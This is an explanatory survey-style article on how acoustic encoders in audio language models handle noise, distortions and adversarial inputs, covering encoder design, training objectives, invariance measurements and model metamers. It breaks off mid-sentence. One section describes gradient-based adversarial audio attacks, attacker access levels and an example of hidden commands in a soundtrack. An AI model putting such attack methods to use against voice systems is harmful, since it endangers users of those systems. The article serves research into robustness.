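# Robustness of the acoustic encoder in audio language models to adversarial and unusual inputs

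## How sound reaches the language model

An audio language model is a language model that accepts sound as well as text. Users can give it a voice message, a recorded meeting or half a minute of street noise and ask about it, and it replies in text or, in some products, in speech. In most such models, a separate neural network called the acoustic encoder ("encoder" for short) first turns the recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), known as the recording's representation. The language model works from these vectors instead of the sound wave, so it misses any information the encoder leaves out and receives anything an outsider manages to insert into them.

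Developers train an encoder on one collection of sound, but people use it in kitchens, cars and call centres, and some of them will try to fool it. Robustness is how reliably the whole system gives the right answer under those conditions. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the standard design as three parts in sequence: the encoder, an adapter (a small network that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space) and the language model.

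### Thirty seconds of speech, step by step

Many audio language models use the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper's software first resamples a recording to 16,000 samples a second, so 30 seconds of sound becomes 480,000 numbers. Sampling at that rate cannot capture frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so any higher frequencies are lost before a neural network processes the audio.

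The next step produces a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency band on a logarithmic scale. A 25-millisecond window moves along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, so 480,000 samples yield 3,000 frames. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, used 80 frequency bands per frame. The later version large-v3, which is part of the open Mistral AI models described in *Voxtral* (2025), uses 128 bands, giving a grid of 384,000 values. The spectrogram discards phase, the exact alignment of the waves within each window.

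Two small convolution layers then combine neighbouring frames, three at a time. The second moves in steps of two, which halves 3,000 frames to 1,500 positions. Each position therefore draws on five frames, or 65 milliseconds of sound, although the positions are only 20 milliseconds apart. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) also gives the 65-millisecond figure. The next 32 layers are Transformer layers, in which every position can draw on every other, so a click 2 seconds into the recording can in principle alter the vector for a position 25 seconds in.

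| Stage | Size for 30 seconds | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform at 16,000 samples a second | 480,000 samples | 480,000 |
| Log-mel spectrogram (large-v3) | 3,000 frames × 128 bands | 384,000 |
| Encoder output (large-v3) | 1,500 vectors × 1,280 | 1,920,000 |
| After the adapter of xVox-Audio-Captioner | 750 vectors × 3,584 | 2,688,000 |

The encoder outputs four times as many numbers as there were audio samples, so its training is a more likely cause of information loss than a lack of room. Training rewards the encoder for keeping some features of sound but not others.

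The adapter usually shortens the sequence and changes the width of the vectors. *Whisper-AuT* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Salesforce's xVox-Audio-Captioner as its reference design. That model averages the encoder's vectors in pairs, then expands each average from 1,280 numbers to the 3,584 its language model requires. Voxtral merges every four vectors into one, which leaves 375 vectors for 30 seconds of audio. The adapter is much smaller than the components it connects. In Voxtral Mini, it has 25 million parameters, compared with 640 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the language model.

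Much of this shortening barely affects accuracy, at least on easy speech. Cho and colleagues deleted every second output vector of the largest Whisper model. This changed its share of wrong words from 4.31% to 4.30% on clean read speech, and from 11.66% to 12.70% on volunteers' recordings of mixed quality. Mistral's team tried several rates and found 12.5 vectors a second about right. At 6.25 a second, the error rate on French rose by more than one percentage point.

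A recording shorter than 30 seconds is padded to the full length, so a three-second question reaches the encoder followed by 27 seconds of padding. Mistral's team tried removing the padding and retrained the encoder to work without it, but French transcription got half a point worse, so they kept the padding.

The language model finally receives the 375 vectors in the same sequence as the tokens of any typed text. The audio is never transcribed, so a text filter has nothing from the audio to check until the model answers.

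### Continuous features, discrete tokens, hybrids and cascades

The chain above passes on continuous features, which are vectors whose entries can take any value, so a slight change in the sound can shift them slightly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni is a current example. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) states that the model's encoder emits one vector every 160 milliseconds, or about 188 for 30 seconds of sound. Voxtral lost accuracy at this rate, but Mistral's adapter had to compress the output of an encoder built for a much higher rate, whereas Alibaba trained its encoder at this rate from the start.

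Other developers give the language model discrete audio tokens. A network called a codec replaces each short stretch of sound with the number of an entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model treats these numbers like words. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model of this type. Its codebook has 4,096 entries, so each token carries at most 12 bits. The codec emits 40 tokens a second, or 1,200 for the half-minute recording, so the whole recording reaches the language model as at most 14,400 bits, less than two kilobytes. Rounding to the nearest entry may remove a small disturbance or may change one token into another.

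In Apertus, a codec does the work of an encoder before the language model runs, and the model itself has no encoder. Other models make their tokens directly from a speech encoder's output. The tokeniser in *LongCat-Next* (2026) runs the sound through Whisper's encoder and then rounds the result. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) points out that such tokens inherit the biases of the encoder's features. Switching to tokens therefore does not by itself remove an encoder's blind spots.

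Hybrid models take in both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER, 2026) describes a model that receives 25 of each per second as separate streams, with the vectors providing acoustic detail and the tokens included mainly so that the model can also produce speech. Kimi-Audio, described in *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2025), adds Whisper features to token embeddings to form a single sequence. These categories are not always applied consistently, and *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies Kimi-Audio as a discrete-token model.

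Luo and colleagues say that tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep tone and emotion but give attackers more ways in. This trade-off is plausible, but they state it as a general principle rather than a measured result.

A few very recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and feeds each one to the language model after a single linear step. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this model the same speech alongside different texts and pictures. In the first 12 of its 48 layers, the representation of the speech hardly changed with the accompanying text or picture, much as if a dedicated encoder had computed it in isolation. These early layers seem to act as an encoder, so questions about what an encoder keeps and drops apply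 to them too.

All of these differ from a cascade, which first transcribes the speech and then gives only the text to a language model. A cascade discards tone of voice, accent, emotion and background sound, so the language model may miss that a caller is frightened. It also limits attacks, because a manipulated sound can influence the language model only through the words in the transcript.

It is harder to say whether transcribing speech first makes a cascade more robust in everyday use. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 audio language models on spoken questions disturbed in nine ways, including stuttering, pauses and music. On average, a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95% of its normal accuracy, and the audio language models kept 82%. But GPT-4o is a much stronger language model than the ones most of the 22 were built on, and the audio language model Kimi-Audio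 kept 98%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of transcribing first. Transcription also lowered GPT-4o's score on undisturbed questions, from 64.4 with the written text to 60.7 with Whisper's transcript.

### What encoders learn from

An encoder's training determines which features of sound remain in its representation. To build Whisper, OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and trained an encoder together with a decoder, a second network that writes out the text. Training adjusted the encoder only to reduce errors in the predicted text. Makers of audio language models keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

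Training of this kind rewards an encoder more for separating "fifteen" from "fifty" than for separating rain from frying. Qiu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the unmodified Whisper large-v3, and it assigned 54.5% of clips to the correct one of 50 classes of environmental sound. After they retrained Whisper on a mixture of 80% speech, 10% environmental sound and 10% music, accuracy rose to 77.5%, with no loss on spoken keywords. The weakness therefore came largely from the training data, and adding a modest amount of other sound repaired much of it.

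HuBERT and WavLM are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts. Training hides stretches of a recording and has the network use the surrounding sound to predict which of a set of automatically derived sound categories belongs in each gap. WavLM's developers also mixed other voices and noise into some of the recordings but kept the clean speech as the prediction target. Because this training doesn't tie the representation to spelling, more of the speaker's voice and manner can survive. Radford and colleagues argued that such an encoder lacks an equally good decoder, so users have to fine-tune it on a particular dataset and it may pick up that dataset's quirks.

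CLAP, short for contrastive language-audio pretraining, trains two networks to match sounds with descriptions. One encodes a clip and the other encodes a caption, such as "a dog barks in the rain". Training moves the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart. The vectors therefore mostly capture what people tend to mention in captions, which is seldom the exact words spoken.

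Newer models increasingly have their own encoders. For Qwen3-Omni, the Qwen Team replaced Whisper with an encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), and Qwen3.5-Omni used 40 million. Of the 20 million hours, 80% was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10% was speech in other languages, and 10% was data for broader audio understanding. The scale is new, but the objective is still mostly transcription, so Qwen3-Omni's encoder probably shares some of Whisper's biases.

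Developers sometimes change the pretrained encoder when they train an audio language model. NAVER kept its Whisper-based encoder frozen throughout training. *FireRedAudio* (2026) first trained only the adapter, so that its random initial weights would not damage the trained networks on either side, and adjusted the encoder later. The difference matters because an attacker may have a copy of the original encoder.

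### Accidents and attacks

Unusual input is natural or accidental sound that differs from the training data, with no attacker involved. An example is a person who stutters asking for train times while the radio plays. Whether input is unusual depends on the training data, not on how difficult people find it. In the test by Liu and colleagues, human judges had little trouble with repeated syllables and words, but the Whisper and GPT-4o cascade kept only 83% of its accuracy on them, compared with 98% on speech with background music.

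An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sound, computed to make a model fail or give a chosen output. For example, an attacker could alter a video's soundtrack so that people hear a faint hiss under the dialogue, while a nearby voice assistant processes the sound as a request to unlock the front door.

The attacker replaces the recording *x* with *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is a list of small changes, one per sample, and no change may exceed a limit *ε*, called the perturbation budget. The attacker then looks for the *δ* within the budget that brings the model's output as close as possible to the wanted one or, if any mistake will do, as far as possible from the right one. Every stage from waveform to continuous features has a usable slope, so an attacker with a copy of the network can use calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each of the 480,000 samples. Aloufi and colleagues used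 two standard methods. One takes a single step in the helpful direction, and the other takes many small steps, bringing *δ* back within the budget whenever it exceeds it.

### Measuring the damage

Signal-to-noise ratio measures, in decibels, how strong the wanted sound is relative to the added noise. It is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their root-mean-square amplitudes, a kind of average. A higher figure means quieter noise relative to the signal; at 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and below that the noise is stronger. Suppose speech averages 0.1 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and the added noise averages 0.01. The ratio is 10, its logarithm is 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. If the perturbation budget allows no sample to change by more than 0.01, the average change cannot exceed 0.01 either, so the signal-to-noise ratio for this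 speech cannot fall below 20 decibels.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If a system transcribes "switch off the kitchen light" as "switch on the kitchen light", it makes one error in five words, or 20%. The rate can exceed 100% when a system adds words that weren't spoken. The calculation ignores meaning, so transcribing "off" as "on" counts the same as transcribing "the" as "a". Differences in spelling and formatting also inflate the rate. When Radford and colleagues standardised both before counting errors, Whisper's word error rate fell by as much as half on several datasets.

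Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 recordings, the model answers 90 of them wrongly, and in 12 cases it gives the exact sentence the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 90% if the goal was any error and 12% if it was that sentence. Two published rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same goal and the same budget.

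### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute how any change in the sound affects the final answer. Anyone who downloads Voxtral or Apertus 1.5 has this access.

A grey-box attacker knows the encoder but not the language model behind it. They can calculate exactly how a perturbation changes the encoder's output vectors, but not how the language model will respond. This situation is realistic because Whisper's weights are public and a company can connect its encoder to a private language model. If the company has adjusted the encoder, the attacker's copy only approximates it.

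A black-box attacker can only send recordings to a model and read its replies. Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an online interface, and an attacker with only this access must either find an attack by trial and error or build one on another model and hope it also works on Qwen3.5-Omni.

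## What an encoder ignores and what it reacts to

Added hiss, a slight rise in pitch and a swap of a recording's two halves all alter the waveform, but they alter an encoder's output by very different amounts. An encoder's sensitivity to a change is the drift that the change causes, meaning the distance between the representations of the recording before and after. If Φ is the encoder, *x* the recording and *T*(*x*) the changed recording, the usual measure is cosine distance:

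drift = 1 − Φ(*x*) · Φ(*T*(*x*)) / (‖Φ(*x*)‖ ‖Φ(*T*(*x*))‖)

The drift is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An encoder's invariance set contains every change *T* whose drift stays below a small threshold across the recordings of interest.

No later layer can tell two recordings apart if their representations are identical, but a later layer can in principle amplify even a slight difference. Researchers nearly always measure invariance approximately, treating differences below a threshold as no change, so a change to a recording can belong to the invariance set and still slightly alter the representation.

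### Why the training task decides both

An encoder trained on transcripts gains little by distinguishing a man reading a sentence in a car from a woman reading it in a kitchen, because the transcript is the same. It does have to register word order, because swapping two words changes the transcript. The demands are nearly the opposite for an encoder trained to label sounds, since shuffling a bark doesn't change its label, but a large change in pitch can make one sound source resemble another. A codec has to rebuild the waveform, so it needs to keep the hiss as well as the voice.

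A network can also fail to learn features that matter to the task if easier ones are enough during training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by adding one pixel to each training picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that identified the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures but misread 74% of test pictures that lacked the pixel, because it did not have to learn more about the digits' shapes once it could use the pixel.

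They describe the gap with information theory. In a network that loses nothing on the way, the information that an input *x* carries about its label *y* splits into two parts:

I(*y*; *x*) = I(*y*; *s*) + I(*y*; *n* | *s*)

Here *s* stands for the features that the classifier uses and *n* for everything else. Ordinary training increases the useful information in *s* but doesn't penalise useful information left in *n*, which goes unused even when *s* stops being reliable. The same could happen in speech recognition. If word order nearly always shows that a sentence is a question, training does little to make an encoder keep the speaker's rising pitch.

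### Six encoders under the same distortions

Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, applied identical distortions to the input of six encoders. The material was 2,620 clips of read English and 2,000 five-second environmental sounds. Jeong grouped the distortions by what they do to the sound:

- Mild variation: pitch up or down by one or two semitones, and tempo 10% slower or faster.
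- Signal damage: white noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 60 down to −5 decibels, removal of high frequencies, and reverberation lasting between 0.1 and 2 seconds.
- A changed source: pitch shifts of four or eight semitones, and shifted resonances at constant pitch, which make a speaker or object seem a different size.
- Reordering: playing the clip backwards, or cutting it into pieces between 1 and 0.1 seconds long and shuffling them.

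The yardstick was the Fréchet audio distance, which developers of sound generators use to compare two collections of clips. It reduces each clip to one vector and describes each collection by the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of its vectors. The distance is then

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

where the first term measures how far the centre of the collection has moved and the second how much its spread has changed.

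Raw distances differ widely between encoders. Heavy noise raised the distance for EnCodec, an audio codec, to 148.8, while CLAP's distance barely reached 1 under any distortion. Jeong therefore divided log(1 + distance) by log(1 + the largest distance recorded for the same encoder). A score of 0 means no reaction, and 1 means the strongest reaction that encoder showed in the experiment.

| Encoder | Training task | Mild variation | Signal damage | Changed source | Reordering |
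|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Transcription | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |
| VGGish | Sound classification | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
| AudioMAE | Filling in hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.355 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compression | 0.149 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| CLAP | Matching sounds with captions | 0.306 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Self-supervised learning | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |

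Higher scores mean stronger reactions throughout. (Jeong gives the mild-variation result as a tolerance, which is 1 minus the score here.)

Whisper reacted more than three times as strongly to reordering as to signal damage. Its average score was 0.23 for noise and 0.14 for reverberation, and raising the pitch by one semitone produced a score of only 0.04. The same pitch change produced a score of 0.36 in VGGish, an older sound classifier. Jeong attributes this to classification training, which packs the examples of each class so tightly together that even a small shift looks like a departure from the class. EnCodec did almost the reverse of Whisper, reacting strongly to signal damage and barely to reordering.

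These profiles fit the training tasks well, but each score is relative to the encoder's own maximum, so the table shows what each encoder reacts to most and can't rank the six by absolute robustness. If EnCodec's maximum is 148.8 and CLAP's is 1, a score of 0.48 corresponds to a distance of about 10 for EnCodec and about 0.4 for CLAP. The scaling also makes an encoder's scores depend on each other. If Whisper's largest distance came from shuffled sound, for example, that distance lowered its score for noise.

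A separate problem is that averaging over time can hide the effect of shuffling. To get one vector per clip, Jeong averaged the output vectors of every encoder except CLAP, which does its own pooling. If an encoder computes each vector from a short stretch of sound, shuffling the stretches mostly reorders the vectors and barely changes their average. EnCodec consists mainly of convolutions, which combine neighbouring stretches, so its 0.042 may reflect the averaging more than the encoder. A language model receives the whole sequence and could still detect the new order. In Whisper, each vector depends on the whole clip, so shuffling changes the vectors themselves and therefore their average. Jeong argues that treating the encoders alike isolates the effect of the training task, but they also differ in architecture and training data, and six encoders are too few to separate these influences.

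The Fréchet distance compares whole collections of clips. If an encoder ignores a distortion, the distance must be close to zero, but a distance close to zero doesn't show that the encoder ignores the distortion. The distortion could move every clip's embedding and still leave the collection's mean and spread nearly unchanged.

### Whether ignored information is gone

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper's encoder retains information about background sounds, even though these sounds harm its transcripts less than those of other recognisers. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on each of its 32 layers to identify which of 50 environmental sounds a clip contained. In the other recognisers, deeper layers carried less of this information. Whisper's deepest layer still carried it, and the best classification accuracy was higher for Whisper than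 for the others.

Gong and colleagues concluded that Whisper encodes the type of background noise rather than removing the noise, and transcribes the speech accordingly. As evidence, they found that when a classifier could identify a sound from Whisper's last layer, Whisper tended to cope better with that sound playing 10 decibels louder than the speech. Whisper coped badly with most of the sounds that the classifier couldn't identify. This correlation has another possible explanation, though. A sound with a distinctive spectrum may be both easier to identify and easier to separate from a voice.

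Background noise can move a Whisper vector only a small cosine distance and still be detectable from that vector. Cosine distance is computed over all 1,280 numbers in the vector. Rain might shift the vector only slightly and in only a few directions, but if the shift is consistent, a classifier can learn to give those directions a large weight.

It is less clear how much of this reaches a language model, because most audio language models take only the encoder's last layer. On AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with 527 sound labels, a simple classifier scored a mean average precision of 20.3 out of 100 using the last layer and 32.4 using a weighted mix of all layers. Information about background sound therefore becomes harder to extract by the last layer.

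The results of such tests also depend heavily on the set-up. On the 50 environmental sounds, Gong and colleagues reached 87.0% from the last layer of an earlier Whisper version, while Qiu and colleagues later reported 54.5% for large-v3. The model version and the classifier's training both differed. A low score shows that one classifier failed to find the information, but a better one might find it.

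A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view inside an encoder. It is a second network that rebuilds each of the encoder's vectors by combining a few features from a long list it has learned. Because only a few features are active at once, many of them represent something a person can name.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small Whisper encoder and a small HuBERT encoder. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Individual features responded to laughter, sighs and sneezes in both encoders. They found a feature for whispering only in HuBERT, and it detected whispering only roughly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6 out of 1. Automatic captioning identified other features for ringing alarms, high-pitched beeps and birdsong. No single feature reliably detected breathing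 or animal sounds, which the encoders probably represent through many features together.

Traits were much easier to find in these features than to remove. Between 10 and 150 features captured most of the information for two-way distinctions such as clean versus noisy speech, but Aparin and colleagues had to suppress about 2,000 to erase a trait completely. Because of this redundancy, deleting a single feature is unlikely to fix a vulnerability, although the same team used about a hundred features to reduce false detections of speech.

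HuBERT and Whisper had few features in common at the last layer, where only 180 of the 6,144 features in one encoder had a counterpart in the other that was active on largely the same recordings. By comparison, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same HuBERT layer from different random starts shared 3,164 features. HuBERT and Whisper learned from different data as well as different tasks, so the small overlap can't be attributed to the task alone.

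Whisper's encoder weakens some details of the sound. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes WhisperPro, a modified Whisper encoder that was also trained to reconstruct the sound. Small classifiers predicted emotion, speaker identity, pitch and loudness more accurately from WhisperPro's vectors than from Whisper's. WhisperPro's transcripts were also slightly more accurate, so Whisper evidently didn't need to weaken those details to transcribe well.

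The clearest loss of information occurs in a different encoder, the one in Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested this model and three audio language models with Whisper-type encoders on recordings in which the same speakers say the same words with different emotions. In the three Whisper-type models, a linear classifier identified the emotion from the adapter's output 69 to 72% of the time. In Phi-4-multimodal, accuracy never passed 52% at any depth of the encoder, and an untrained copy of the network did better. The same encoder still preserved the difference between questions and statements, which was identified with 79% accuracy, so losing one feature of the voice doesn't imply losing another. The worry about rising pitch is therefore unfounded for these models, at least on clean recordings.

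Even when the encoder captures information about a sound, the language model may not use it. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected several encoders in turn to the same language model and compared the model's answers with what a linear classifier could read from the encoder. On musical instrument notes, the classifier reached 97% accuracy with Whisper-Small, while the model's multiple-choice answers were right 14% of the time. The information was still readable in the language model's last layer. Retraining only the few output weights that produce the answer letters recovered 30 to 42 percentage points of accuracy on average, depending on the encoder.

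Jo and colleagues also tried replacing Whisper with encoders taken from codecs, expecting them to preserve more of the sound. Whisper-Small still did best at recognising emotion and captioning sounds. So if a chatbot fails to mention a barking dog, we can't safely infer that its encoder ignored the barking. A detail that reaches the last layer of the language model may also give an attacker something to manipulate, even if ordinary answers never depend on it.

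### Two opposite faults

Whether invariance is good or bad depends on what listeners notice. Jacobsen and colleagues set a model's decision *D* against the judgement *o* of an ideal observer, who for speech would be a careful human listener. When a recording *x* becomes *x*′, the model can go wrong in two ways:

- Excessive sensitivity: *o*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*) but *D*(*x*′) ≠ *D*(*x*). A faint hiss leaves the words unchanged for a listener, and the model transcribes something else.
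- Excessive invariance: *o*(*x*′) ≠ *o*(*x*) but *D*(*x*′) = *D*(*x*). A listener hears a different word or a frightened tone, and the model responds as before.

Most work on adversarial perturbations tests for excessive sensitivity, because a small perturbation budget almost guarantees that listeners won't notice the change. To expose excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. They combined the 1,000 class scores of one image with the remaining output values of another and ran the network in reverse. This produced images that looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. They found the same fault in a conventional network, which can't run backwards, by searching for such images step by step. The reversible classifier was about as accurate as standard ones of its time, so its ordinary test results didn't reveal the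 problem.

### Sounds that are equal only to a model

A model metamer is a sound that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural recording but may sound nothing like it. The term comes from vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that people see as the same colour. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) introduced the use of model metamers, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many more models.

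Researchers make a metamer by starting from white noise and gradually adjusting it until the activity it produces at a chosen stage of the network matches the activity for a real recording. They accept the result only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of recordings and the network gives the metamer and the original the same label. If the network's invariances resemble those of human hearing, people should also recognise the word in the metamer.

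In the 2023 experiment, 20 listeners heard two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options. The metamers came from two networks trained on the same task. Listeners could recognise metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy dropped sharply for those from the late stages, which sounded like noise even though the networks still recognised the words.

A sound that people hear as plain hiss but the model recognizes as "open" shows both faults, depending on what it is compared with. If it is compared with a clear recording of "open", the model has missed a difference that is obvious to any listener. Attackers are more interested in the comparison with ordinary hiss, where the model has reacted to a difference that nobody hears.

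Many of these invariances were specific to one network. When Feather and colleagues tested the other networks on one network's late-stage metamers, they often failed to recognise them, and their recognition rates closely tracked people's. Recognising words therefore doesn't require these particular invariances. But both auditory networks only had to name one word per clip, a much narrower task than Whisper's, so the effect may differ in size in the encoders of audio language models.

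In the 2019 study, redesigning the networks to reduce aliasing made metamers easier to recognise, though those from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable. Aliasing is the distortion that arises when a network skips samples without smoothing them first. In 2023, adversarial training, in which a network is trained on perturbed sounds with the correct labels, made metamers easier to recognise in four of five cases when the perturbations were applied to the waveform. It helped more when they were applied to the network's spectrogram-like input stage. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit.

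But a network's resistance to attack did not reliably predict how well it did on the metamer measure. Across 17 auditory networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.63, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, the researchers saw no obvious relationship.

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than classifiers without this training. This is likely because the training rewards giving the same answer for every change within the perturbation budget, including the few that alter the content.

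This seems to contradict the auditory results, but the tests differ. Jacobsen and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes within the budget, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and used whatever metamer the search produced. A network could get worse on the most harmful changes even as it improves on typical ones. A developer who trains an encoder to ignore hiss would therefore need to check that a faint "not" in the middle of a sentence still changes its output.

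## Everyday noise, rooms and accents

If a kettle boils while someone dictates a message, the encoder's vectors change, but the transcript may stay the same. In that case, the recording shows drift (a change in the vectors) but no damage (a loss of accuracy on a task). It would be useful if drift predicted damage, because measuring drift requires only a clean and a noisy copy of a recording, while measuring damage requires a task with known answers.

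### How a large drift can do no damage

An imaginary encoder whose vectors have only two numbers is enough to separate drift from damage. Suppose a later layer decides whether a speaker said "on" or "off" by computing the score *w* · *e*, where *e* is the encoder's vector and *w* is a fixed pair of weights. A positive score means "on". Let *w* = (1, 0) and *e* = (1, 4), which gives a score of 1. Now compare two noises that each move the vector by 4 units:

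- A fan adds (0, −4), a shift at right angles to *w*. The vector becomes (1, 0) and the score stays at 1, so the answer is still "on". The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is 1/√17, or 0.24, so the drift is 0.76.
- A cough adds (−4, 0), a shift along the line of *w*. The vector becomes (−3, 4), the score falls to −3 and the answer flips to "off". The cosine is 13/(5√17), or 0.63, so the drift is 0.37.

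The fan causes twice as much drift as the cough but does no damage. Any linear score changes by *w* · (*e*′ − *e*), so it depends only on the part of the shift along *w*, which cosine distance does not take into account. Another task would have different weights, and a layer with *w* = (0, 1) would be affected only by the fan. This may explain why Whisper can transcribe well in noise even though, as Gong and colleagues found, its vectors reveal the type of noise.

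### Noise over speech and noise in the pauses

*Quieter Than the Room* (Kovalev and Manocha, 2026) measured drift and damage under the same noises. It used eight encoders: two sizes of HuBERT, three versions of WavLM, two of Whisper and one of wav2vec 2.0. Kovalev and Manocha froze each encoder and trained small networks on its output, using only clean audio, for four tasks: recognising the intent of a voice command, recognising emotion, checking whether two recordings have the same speaker, and transcribing speech.

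They then added white noise or one of six recorded sounds: church bells, a hand saw, sheep, insects, a ticking clock and breaking glass. Each sound played throughout the recording, only during speech, or only in the pauses. They set the signal-to-noise ratio using the sound's level while it was audible, so the silence between clock ticks didn't lower the measured noise level.

Drift predicted damage well when a sound ran through the whole recording. Kovalev and Manocha compared the drift and damage rankings of the seven sounds using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation was 0.81 at 20 decibels, 0.86 at 10 and 0.88 at 0. Ranking the sounds by how much of the time they were audible gave only 0.65 to 0.70. With only seven sounds, though, a few swapped places would change these figures noticeably.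 The drift results also cover only seven encoders, leaving out wav2vec 2.0 because its distances were about a thousand times smaller than the others' and gave unstable results.

Greater drift no longer went with greater harm when the same sounds were moved between speech and pauses. At 30 decibels, nearly every combination of sound and encoder showed more drift when the sound was in the pauses, but sounds over speech usually did more harm to intent recognition, speaker checks and transcription. At 20 decibels, the more continuous sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses.

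Part of the explanation is that they calculated drift by averaging all of a recording's vectors, including those from the pauses, which took up about half of each clip in one of their datasets. A faint hum stands out more in a near-silent pause than under a voice, but a pause has few words for a transcriber to miss. The choice of layer matters too. In a test with white noise at 20 decibels, noise in the pauses caused 2.4 times as much drift as noise over speech in the last layer, but only 1.7 times as much in the mix of layers that the intent classifier used. Noise over speech still did more harm, even though it caused less drift in both cases.

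Emotion recognition followed this pattern only weakly. At 20 decibels, noise over speech was more harmful in 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Emotion recognition was also easy to disrupt. The most harmful continuous sound, played about as loudly as the background already in the recordings, cut accuracy by 9 to 13 points on every encoder.

Kovalev and Manocha measured drift against the difference between two takes, using recordings of actors who said the same sentence twice in the same manner. White noise, pink noise or a steady chord in the pauses could move the vectors of the self-supervised encoders as far as a second take did, even at 24 to 34 decibels below the recording's own background. For the two Whisper encoders, the noise had to be louder, at 4 to 18 decibels below the background. An alarm set to go off whenever drift exceeded the difference between two takes would therefore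 go off for sounds far quieter than the background noise.

Noise in a pause also alters the vectors for the speech around it. At the edge of the pause, some speech vectors are computed partly from noisy samples. The noise affects more distant vectors through the Transformer layers, which mix a weighted average of information from other positions into each vector. It changes both the information from the pause and the weights.

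Kovalev and Manocha isolated this second effect by keeping only speech vectors whose own stretch of input contained no added sound. The average of these vectors still drifted 0.28 times as far as the average of all vectors. The drift was greatest next to the noise and levelled off about 200 milliseconds away, roughly the length of a syllable. Discarding the vectors from the pauses therefore removes only some of the effects of noise in those pauses.

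### Cascades and audio language models in babble

In an audio language model, the encoder's vectors pass through an adapter and billions more parameters, which could reduce or amplify a disturbance. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared four such models with cascades that used Whisper to transcribe. If the audio *A* contains almost no information about the right answer *Y* beyond what is in its transcript *T*, so that I(*A*; *Y* | *T*) ≈ 0, then an audio language model should behave like a cascade built on the same language model and make the same mistakes.

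In quiet conditions, this was nearly true of Ultravox, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B. When Ultravox and a cascade using the same Llama model both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time.

Billa tested tasks that can be done from a transcript alone, adding babble, the sound of several people talking at once, as loud as the speaker. A cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points. The audio language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of these tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. It led the cascade by 2.0 points on clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 points in babble.

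Billa credits Whisper's training on varied audio for the cascade's resilience. If that training worked mainly through the encoder, other models with a Whisper encoder should share the benefit. The four models in the test use these encoders:

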